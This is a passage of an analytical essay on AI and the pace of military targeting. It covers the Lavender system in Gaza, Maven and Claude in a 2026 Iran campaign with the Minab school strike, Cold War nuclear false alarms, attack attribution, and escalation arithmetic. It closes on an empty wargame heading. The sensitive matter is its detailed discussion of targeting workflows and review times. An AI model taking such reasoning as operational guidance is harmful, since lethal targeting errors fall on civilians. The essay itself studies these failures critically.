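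Under a common definition, "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The definition also appears in a treaty on mines that the United States has joined. The law therefore requires more of a staff that has a week and can order new satellite images than of a platoon leader under fire, who may have seconds to work out where the shots are coming from.

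The duty also begins before the deadline. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote in 2000 that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. A force that neglects its target files for years can't defend itself just by arguing that nothing more was possible in the last few hours.

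A force that sets its own deadline has less justification for rushing its checks than one whose enemy sets it. The strongest counterargument is that surprise has military value. The Los Angeles Times reports that planners in February 2026 wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a slower campaign might have led to American deaths. The law allows commanders to weigh this. But while surprise explains why the missiles had to arrive together, it doesn't justify including every target on the list. If a staff have time to check 900 of 1,000 targets properly, they can attack those 900 and leave the rest for the next day. By the earlier inequality, waiting does little harm when the remaining targets are buildings, but it may do great harm when they are missile launchers about to fire.

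### Lavender in Gaza

Armed forces can set such a pace because software produces targets much faster than people did. The most detailed testimony about the effect on review comes from Gaza. Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. The officers described software that gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

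According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software was right about 90% of the time, and got permission to use its lists without examining the reasons behind each name. Some said the remaining review took about 20 seconds and mostly confirmed that the person was a man, since the groups had no women in their armed wings.

Even that check has some value. If the software's mistakes fell equally on men and women, the check would remove half of them and reduce the error rate from 10% to about 5%. But it would not protect a policeman or rescue worker whose phone calls resembled a fighter's, or a man using a phone that once belonged to a fighter. Abraham's sources mentioned mistakes of these kinds.

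A longer review would have been feasible. Ten minutes for each of 37,000 names is about 6,200 hours, or three weeks' work for 50 analysts. Israel had reasons for urgency after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but most of the people on the list were not about to fire at anyone. Abraham's sources said the army often waited until a marked man went home and then bombed the house, and that sometimes he had left before the bomb fell. In those cases the army had identified the man long before the attack but did not make a final check before bombing.

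The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. But it gave no review times, so its reply doesn't directly contradict the officers who recalled 20-second reviews, and a directive doesn't show what people did under pressure. The officers' testimony is good evidence that some reviews involved almost no checking, but it is weak evidence about the average review, because the officers were few and anonymous and nobody has published records that would show how typical their experience was.

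### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

Maven works on a wider range of targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, it combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. An opinion essay in War on the Rocks states that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war and helped to generate and prioritise targets, but it does not explain which parts of the work Claude did and which Maven's older software did. This matters because a language model that summarises reports for an analyst affects a strike much less than one that ranks the targets.

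The essay also calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. Like the rate of one target every three minutes, this figure doesn't show how long each review took. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have 72 minutes per target. The actual review times are not public.

A faster campaign can produce more wrong strikes even if the software does not make the target files less accurate. Suppose one file in 200 is wrong and no later check catches it. A force that attacks 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one every four days on average. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit five wrong ones a day. To keep the daily number of mistakes the same at the faster pace, the force would need checks that let through only a twentieth as many errors per target.

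### The school in Minab

The missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure of 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, says there has been no final count.

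The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is strong, although Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within days, US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry then concluded that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had made a targeting mistake. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, The Week's summary of reports by several news organisations, traces the mistake to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

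The school grounds had belonged to a neighbouring naval base until about 2015. Satellite images show that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it. At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the staff loaded the site into Maven with that label.

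The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, concluded in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile and means that the attackers misidentified the building. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the mission's standard of proof as "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, so it is unlikely to have been biased in Tehran's favour.

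The mission found that the failure to verify was reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It considered the strike a war crime on that basis, though international courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough for such a crime. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department did not consider its findings credible. Neither has offered another explanation of why the school was a target.

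Some facts about the strike remain unsettled. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation emphasise the outdated classification. Both accounts could be true if the staff believed that he was in a building of the naval compound. His presence would have been a reason to hurry, since he might leave. But the staff would still have needed to ask who else was inside, because the presence of more than 100 children would weigh very heavily in any judgement of proportionality.

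It is also unclear how far apart the missiles arrived. Photograph captions in early coverage, including Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, mention two strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions specialist who examined images and videos for Reuters thought that the school and the compound had been hit at nearly the same time. The duty to suspend an attack would become central if there was a 40-minute gap, because someone might have been able to see children running out and divert the second missile. Without that gap, the last chance to stop the attack came before the first impact.

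The Pentagon could settle much of this. In March it appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By October, sources had described a plan to withhold the findings until after the US elections, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. Until it publishes findings, the best account of the causes comes from unnamed officials.

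### What AI had to do with it

Those officials blame AI for less than the phrase "AI bombed a school" implies. A false label existed years before the war, and nobody has reported that Maven generated it. But Maven processed the target with that label, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

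Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to believe that such tools do things the contract doesn't cover.

If the officials are right, the staff were counting on a check that did not exist. This is worse than knowingly going without one, because a reviewer who thinks the software has compared the file with recent images has less reason to make that comparison. People took the lack of a warning as a verdict on the school's age or use, which differs from ordinary automation bias, where people accept a wrong verdict that the software has displayed.

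It's much harder to establish that the strike would not have happened without AI. The Belgrade bombing had nearly the same cause, an outdated database and reviewers who relied on it, and it happened in 1999, when staffs did far more of the work by hand. But a staff without Maven could probably not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and more people would have handled each file, one of whom might have looked at a picture. To settle this, investigators would need to know who opened the Minab file, for how long, and whether similar errors were as common among targets prepared without Maven. The Pentagon has published nothing about whether Claude handled the Minab record.

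Two other decisions may have mattered as much as the software. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise the target list. Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and their combined staff fell by about 90% to fewer than 20. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. They included mapping the civilians around a target and proposing less dangerous ways to attack it.

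### Which check could have caught the error

Almost every step offered some chance to discover the school, but they did not offer equally good ones.

| Check | What could have revealed the school | What officials or reporters have described |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Recent images, or the analyst's note | The note was in an unconnected system |
| No-strike list | A correct entry for the school | Nothing public on whether it had one |
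| Harm estimate | A map of civilian activity | No review by civilian-harm staff |
| Approval | Asking when anyone had last examined the site | A compressed schedule |
| Last look | Children arriving that morning | Nothing public on whether anyone was watching |

Vetting was the best chance to catch the error, because it is the step meant to detect a change of use and the evidence had been available for about eight years. A commander approving hundreds of targets could not be expected to know one building's history, though he could have demanded the date of its last review. The harm estimate would have helped only if whoever made it had questioned the label. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it is unclear whether the missing civilian-harm review would have been enough.

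A simple search would probably have found the school, because it was on public maps. At five minutes per target, searching for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for 20 people. This estimate excludes the difficulty of moving information between public and secret networks. An enemy could also put a false school on a map to protect a headquarters, but a map label only needs to prompt a closer look. The searches seem feasible given that the attacker could choose when to start the campaign.

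Another signature at the end would have done much less, because the person signing would probably have read the same label as everyone else.

### The case for faster analysis

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that speed can pay for better checks. The arithmetic supports them. If a staff have $H$ hours of work available, attack $N$ targets and spend $p$ hours preparing each one, the time left to review each is

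$$r = \frac{H}{N} - p$$

If a staff has 1,000 working hours for 250 targets and spends three hours preparing each one, it has one hour left to review each target. If software cuts preparation to six minutes, the staff has almost four hours for each review. It could instead attack 1,000 targets and review each for 54 minutes, nearly as long as before. At 2,000 targets, each review would shrink to 24 minutes. Whether AI improves or weakens review therefore depends largely on how many extra targets the commander orders.

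The limited evidence suggests that forces tend to use the time AI saves to approve more targets. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that one Maven user could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The Army demonstration in which 20 people did the work of 2,000 doesn't show whether anyone used the time saved to look for mistakes. Before the Iran war, preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours, but the order for an overwhelming attack still shortened the time for finalising targets.

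There is better evidence that slowness lets real threats escape. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* reports that in the 1991 war, patrolling aircrews saw 42 launches by Iraq's mobile Scud missiles but located the launcher precisely enough to attack it only eight times. The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher. One of those missiles killed the 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Software that matched a launch flash to a moving truck within seconds could have saved lives, and a rule that slowed every strike would have given up that benefit. This evidence supports faster searches for launchers but has little bearing on a building that had stood in the same place for years.

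The evidence on accuracy is less favourable. According to the same Bloomberg report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures predate the models now in use, which may well do better, and it is easier to check whether a system has identified a tank in a test than whether it has correctly judged what a building is used for. Faster software could also make strikes more precise by comparing many weapons and attack angles to find the combination that harms the fewest bystanders. This is plausible because the estimate is mostly calculation. But if a building has been misidentified, a more precise strike is more likely to kill the people inside.

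A more promising suggestion, from an essay in War on the Rocks, is to use AI to argue against targets as well as to find them. A program could continuously test each recommendation against legal and strategic criteria, even when human reviewers are exhausted. The essay acknowledges the triage trap and the difficulty of following an AI system's reasoning, and calls for records that investigators can audit. Reviewers of the Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but investigators can't reconstruct the reasons for an AI system's ranking if nobody recorded them.

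After Minab, Palantir added similar functions to Maven, according to a person familiar with the matter. They review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and nobody can judge how well the functions work without knowing how many false alarms they raise and how many errors they miss. If the report is accurate, though, files other than Minab's also had something wrong in them.

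## Uncertain warnings and uncertain attackers

The staff who targeted the school in Minab misidentified the building. Leaders considering a strategic strike in reply to an apparent attack also need to know whether the attack happened and who carried it out. Governments have been wrong about both. American warning screens have shown Soviet missiles that did not exist, and when a missile killed two people in Poland in 2022, early reports blamed the wrong country.

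### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a real attack occurs in 1 in 10,000 warning periods. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one. If the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 1%, not 99%.

Counting cases shows why. A million periods would contain 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also sound in 9,999 of the 999,900 periods when nothing was happening. So

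$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

Now add a second sensor of the same quality that fails for unrelated reasons. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so when both sensors agree the chance of an attack is 98 in 198, or about 50%. Waiting for the second sensor gets rid of 9,899 false alarms and misses one more real attack. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 in 10,000, where it was before the first alarm. (This is the sequential test from earlier, with each alarm multiplying the odds by 99.)

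A leader who fired whenever two sensors agreed would still start a war by mistake in about half of those cases. A third independent sensor would have to agree before the chance that the attack was real reached 99%.

The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". Suppose some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always fools the second one too:

| Share of false alarms that fool both sensors | Chance of attack when both agree |
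|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 50% |
| One in ten | 8% |
| Half | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Even a modest flaw shared by both sensors removes most of the benefit of waiting. A government therefore needs to know what could make both wrong at once, which is harder to test than either sensor's error rate.

The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess. If leaders instead put the chance of a real attack in a given period at 1 in 100, one alarm raises it to 50% and two raise it to 99%. The higher starting figure is reasonable if the danger has grown, but leaders who wrongly believe that war is coming will need very little evidence to act.

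Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the US Senate that officers held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack. The American warning system was designed to detect missiles by two different physical signs. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself.

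Waiting for the radars takes up much of the available time. Satellites gave about 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile from the Soviet Union, and the northern radars about 15, so confirmation took 10 to 15 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner, and an early radar system for detecting such missiles gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

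### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. The warning showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later collection from the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack. Other command posts had the same warning on their screens, so it did not look like a local fault.

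But those screens all took their data from NORAD. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test had entered the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how. The command posts' agreement therefore added no more evidence than the agreement among the reviewers of the Belgrade target.

According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes after the data first appeared to be confident there was no attack. The satellites and radars detected no launches. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. They had also asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request was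 refused for lack of funds.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One seemed able to hit an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the White House about the resulting conference, which ended within minutes, once the missiles' impact points were known. Two sensors agreeing on the launches would not have helped, because the doubt was about where the missiles were going.

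The warning of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing than the one in 1979, but it lasted longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it from declassified records. At 2:25 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles from the Soviet Union. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed.

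Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A faulty computer chip costing less than 50 cents had caused the error. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

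The alert still took 33 minutes to end completely. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference 24 minutes in, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result. Hart and Goldwater defend that conference as a way to ensure everyone knew there was no threat. They conclude that "the total system worked properly" because people evaluated the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable action.

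Podvig is less impressed, because officers could see direct data from satellites and radars but still gave great weight to a display of random numbers, since their checklists told them to respond to it. When NORAD deliberately ran its computers in the faulty configuration on 6 June to reproduce the error, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had formally ended their conference. The officers reached the right conclusion both times, which supports Hart and Goldwater's view. But Podvig's chronology shows that people can know a warning is false and still carry on with the procedure for a real one.

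Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recalled in his memoirs that during one of these alarms a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The assistant first reported 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when he learned in a third call that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The 2,200 figure is consistent with the chip that produced twos, but 250 is not.

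SAC afterwards told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. This check takes only moments because the sensor data is already on the screen. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) examined problems beyond the chip and blamed poor management and inadequate computers for the system's failure to meet its requirements.

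### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet Union also had a false warning, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told the Washington Post that he and his staff spent 15 seconds in shock (Hoffman, 1999, *I Had A Funny Feeling in My Gut*). In less than five minutes, he decided that the warning was false. The reports had come so quickly that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

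Petrov had been told many times that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was "raw" and had been rushed into service. Soviet ground radars showed no attack, but this was weak evidence so early on. They could not detect missiles below the horizon, so even a real attack would not have appeared on them for several minutes.

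Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up near the autumn equinox. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce such glare, but that night it made the glare worse. A second satellite in nearly the same position would probably have given the same false warning. The Soviet Union apparently recognised this, because the following year it added a satellite that watched the same fields from a very different angle.

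Petrov's reasoning was sound but not certain. An attacker trying to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov relied on a belief about American plans that he couldn't confirm from his screen. An officer who had been told to expect a small surprise attack might have passed the warning on. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the Soviet Union relied mainly on retaliating after an attack, so it's too much to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

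### Launch on warning and forces that survive

Some governments keep the option of launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Supporters argue that missiles in silos can't move, so a country that waits for proof may lose them, and an enemy who expects it to wait may be tempted to strike first.

The argument for firing missiles on warning of an attack resembles the one for automatic missile defence, since in both cases only minutes or seconds remain before weapons are destroyed. Unlike a ship's interceptor, which may stop the incoming missile, these missiles do not stop the warheads already on their way. They might destroy some weapons the enemy has not yet used. Otherwise, firing early mainly preserves the ability to retaliate, and it starts the war if the warning is false.

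The danger of waiting therefore depends on how many weapons would survive. A country with 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea could lose every silo while it waited and still retaliate with two-thirds of its warheads. A country with the same silos but only 40 warheads on submarines would lose about nine-tenths. The first country can wait for the radars, and even for the first explosion, but the second has a serious reason not to. Its best remedy is to make its forces harder to destroy, because faster analysis would leave them just as vulnerable.

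In 2006 the United States and Russia both kept large numbers of missiles ready to launch. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting them to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of a launch after a false alarm, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. By that reasoning, the United States is safer from a mistaken Russian launch if it can't easily destroy Russia's missiles.

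Surviving submarines are useful only if somebody can order them to fire. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of America's ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. This is the strongest reason for speed, but it supports getting leaders and communications to safety, for example with airborne command posts, more than it supports an early launch. Starting a bomber's engines also preserves forces, and a commander can recall a bomber after takeoff, unlike a ballistic missile.

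These precautions also carry a risk, because an adversary may see the alert and raise its own. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might do this, a US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic strike if, for example, nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership was lost. A few officers in a bunker would start the process. A leader who trusts such a system has less need to fire on an ambiguous warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. But the final decision would fall to those few officers, who would have the least information. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about how few people were involved and how much was automated.

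### Finding out who did it

Once something has exploded, investigators can usually establish that it happened, but not always who was responsible. They use several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | The weapon's type, maker and sometimes batch | Several countries may use the same weapon |
| Trajectory | Roughly where it came from | Low-flying or turning objects leave gaps in the track |
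| Signals | Launch flashes, radio traffic, control links | The attacker may stay silent or imitate someone else |
| Forensics | Explosive residue, damage patterns, fingerprints | Sea water, fire or rescue work may destroy traces |
| Intelligence | Orders, movements, who paid whom | Sources may lie, and governments can't always publish them |

On 26 March 2010, the South Korean warship Cheonan broke in two and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. That night another South Korean ship fired at a fast contact heading north, which the navy later judged to be a flock of birds. An investigation led by South Korea, with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, raised the wreck and found damage consistent with an explosion under the hull. Seismic stations had recorded a shock around the time of the sinking. In mid-May, a trawler searching the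 seabed brought up a torpedo's propeller and motor, which the team matched to a North Korean export design.

The team blamed North Korea on 20 May, 55 days after the sinking. North Korea denied it, and neither Russia nor China endorsed the finding. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who carried it out. The delay did not weaken South Korea's ability to respond, since its forces were as strong in May as in March. If South Korea had responded immediately, it would have acted without the most persuasive evidence, which was still on the seabed.

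The case of Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, took much less time. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about 90 missiles at Ukraine, an explosion at a grain facility there killed two people. The Associated Press reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, citing an unnamed US intelligence official, but later withdrew the story. Poland's foreign ministry called the missile "Russian-made". Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a deliberate Russian strike could have widened the war.

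Within hours, President Biden said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, the leaders of Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had strayed. Ukraine's president initially insisted it was not Ukrainian, but Polish investigators later reached the same conclusion as NATO.

The debris misled people because Russia and Ukraine both used the same Soviet-designed missile, the S-300. Fragments of an S-300 were about equally likely whichever country had fired, so finding them should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of who was responsible. The trajectory was much more useful evidence. Holding back for ten hours did NATO no military harm, and its radars and satellites had already recorded most of the evidence it needed, whereas investigators of the Cheonan sinking had no such tracking data.

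Poland had a similar surprise in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace. A house in the village of Wyryki lost much of its roof, and early reports blamed a drone. About a week later, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a malfunctioning missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house, and the minister in charge of the security services said that everything pointed that way. A government that counted the house as a Russian hit would have overstated the attack. Russia had sent the drones, but whether it meant them to enter Poland remained in dispute.

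Identifying the person who planted a bomb may reveal little about who ordered it. About three days after an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin in November 2025, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the suspects were two Ukrainian citizens who had worked for Russian intelligence and escaped to Belarus. Their citizenship alone would have pointed to Ukraine. Russia denied involvement, and outsiders can't fully check a conclusion that relies on secret intelligence.

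If attributing an attack takes weeks, the attacker may strike again in the meantime, allies may lose interest, and governments may learn that deniable attacks go unpunished. These risks are good reasons to protect other railways and arrest suspects quickly, but much weaker reasons to bomb someone before the evidence is in, because retaliating against the wrong country leaves the real attacker free and creates a second enemy.

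### What AI could improve, and what it could make worse

Three comparisons showed that the June 1980 alarm was false, and software could have made each one in about a second. It could have checked NORAD's message against the raw sensor data, compared what different command posts were receiving, and tested whether the sequence was physically plausible. NORAD later added simpler programs like this to verify that its messages matched its data. A modern system could compare many more sources and show officers exactly where they conflict. To help identify an attacker, AI could match fragments to known weapons, reconstruct trajectories from incomplete tracks and search years of recorded signals.

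Faster analysis can't make evidence arrive sooner. A radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and investigators had to wait for a trawler to find the torpedo that sank the Cheonan. Software would save the most time where the evidence already exists but nobody has put it together, as with the tracks over Przewodów.

Training is a harder problem because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a system that learns to recognise one must learn largely from simulations and test launches. A program trained on such data would probably have rated the false warning of 1979 as a near-perfect match for an attack, because that warning was itself a simulation. The false warning of 1983 came from sunlight reflected off clouds at an angle that the training data might not have included.

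Combining the sensors into one score could also hide whether they are independent. An officer who sees "attack, 97%" can't tell whether the figure reflects a satellite and a radar that agree or one corrupted feed counted twice. Podvig argues that if the random numbers of 1980 had appeared as an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, and NORAD did not know how the system had produced it, calling NORAD might not have helped. Promises to keep a person in control of nuclear weapons would not fix this, because that person would still be relying on the score. A display that showed each source separately, with its time and origin, would let officers check whether the sources were independent.

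An attacker could also deliberately supply false data. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers could handle a real attack if someone had first fed erroneous data into the system. An enemy could fake an attack, or cause so many false alarms that people stop believing them. In the earlier example, raising the sensor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 10% cuts the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 0.1%. An enemy who corrupts the software that merges data from two sensors in effect gives them a shared flaw, even if the sensors rely on different physics.

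Fabricated evidence could complicate attribution in the same way. Convincing fake audio of an officer giving an order is now easy to make, and an attacker could release it in the first hours, when leaders have little other evidence. Forging a seismic record held by several countries is much harder, as is planting a torpedo motor whose corrosion and explosive traces match those on the wreck.

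## Speed and escalation

The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had to judge whether their own equipment was right. Even when the equipment works, governments can end up in a larger war without intending to, because each reacts to the other's moves and has to guess the next one. Speed could increase this risk if leaders attack for fear of being attacked first, or if automated forces fight each other faster than anyone can stop them. Software might also offer commanders so many targets that they hit some they would otherwise have left alone.

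### Fear of being struck first

Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose work shaped Cold War nuclear strategy, illustrated this fear in 1960 with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar might prefer to leave, and the householder might prefer to let him. But either may shoot, because each suspects the other is about to and knows the other suspects the same of him.

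Suppose a country loses 100 units if the enemy strikes first, 80 if the country strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If $p$ is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the expected loss is $100p$ from waiting and 80 from attacking. A leader who compares only these losses will attack when $p$ exceeds 80%. If new weapons could destroy most of the enemy's forces in one surprise attack, the country might lose only 30 units by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 30%. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and therefore more reason to strike first.

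A force that can quickly find and hit targets gains more from striking first, and a leader with only minutes to decide has less chance to learn that $p$ is low. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports on workshops held by RAND, an American research institute. RAND concluded that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to combine data on enemy missiles might make a state feel much less secure. North Korea, China and Russia all move missiles on launchers so that an enemy can't find them. If their governments believe software can find the launchers, they may act on that belief even if the software doesn't work.

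Fear of this kind has started wars, though rarely. On 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Historians still dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. In a 1995 study, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only two other pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War and China's entry into the Korean War. Leaders usually have good reasons to wait, because striking first may lose them their allies' support and ends any chance that the crisis will pass.

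### Machines that answer each other

The "flash war" argument compares automated forces with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' joint report, one fund's program was selling a huge number of futures contracts regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss that afternoon. The recovery began after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

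CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes the military version of this argument, that the speed of autonomous weapons leads to unintended escalation. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for combat too fast for people to control. It warns that leaders might also find such a war harder to end.

Suppose each side's software answers an attack with one $k$ times as strong. The $n$th reply is then $k^n$ times as strong as the first attack. With $k = 1.2$, the twentieth reply is about 38 times as strong, while with $k = 0.8$ it is only about 1% as strong. The rules for replying therefore determine whether the fighting escalates. Speed determines whether twenty replies take days or seconds, and so whether anyone has time to change the rules.

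Slowing an automated system helps only if somebody is watching it. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices for a biology textbook based on each other's price. About once a day, the programs adjusted the prices, raising them by about 27% each time. Nobody intervened until the price had passed $23 million.

A flash war, in which two automated forces drive each other into a war, is still conjecture. There is no public record of one, and missile defences have had automatic modes for decades without starting a war. One likely reason is that an interceptor destroys only the incoming missile, which gives the enemy's automated systems little to respond to. The risk would be greater if the software could also fire at the launcher. The comparison with markets understates the danger in one respect, because an exchange can pause all trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards,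 while nobody can pause two armies at once or undo their strikes.

### More targets than a commander needs

Talbert's concern about strikes that a commander would otherwise have skipped has a precedent from before AI. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO's commander set his staff a goal of 2,000 targets, and they struggled to find enough that were worth hitting. The CIA, which did not normally pick bombing targets, proposed a building that turned out to be the Chinese embassy. China responded to the bombing by suspending military talks with the United States.

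Software could now fill such a quota in hours, but no published evidence shows that a ready supply of targets has led a commander to widen a war. In Iran in 2026, planners wanted an overwhelming opening attack for other reasons, and Maven made that attack easier to prepare. To show that the long target list increased the number of strikes, investigators would need records of what commanders intended before they saw it.

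### A wargame with human players

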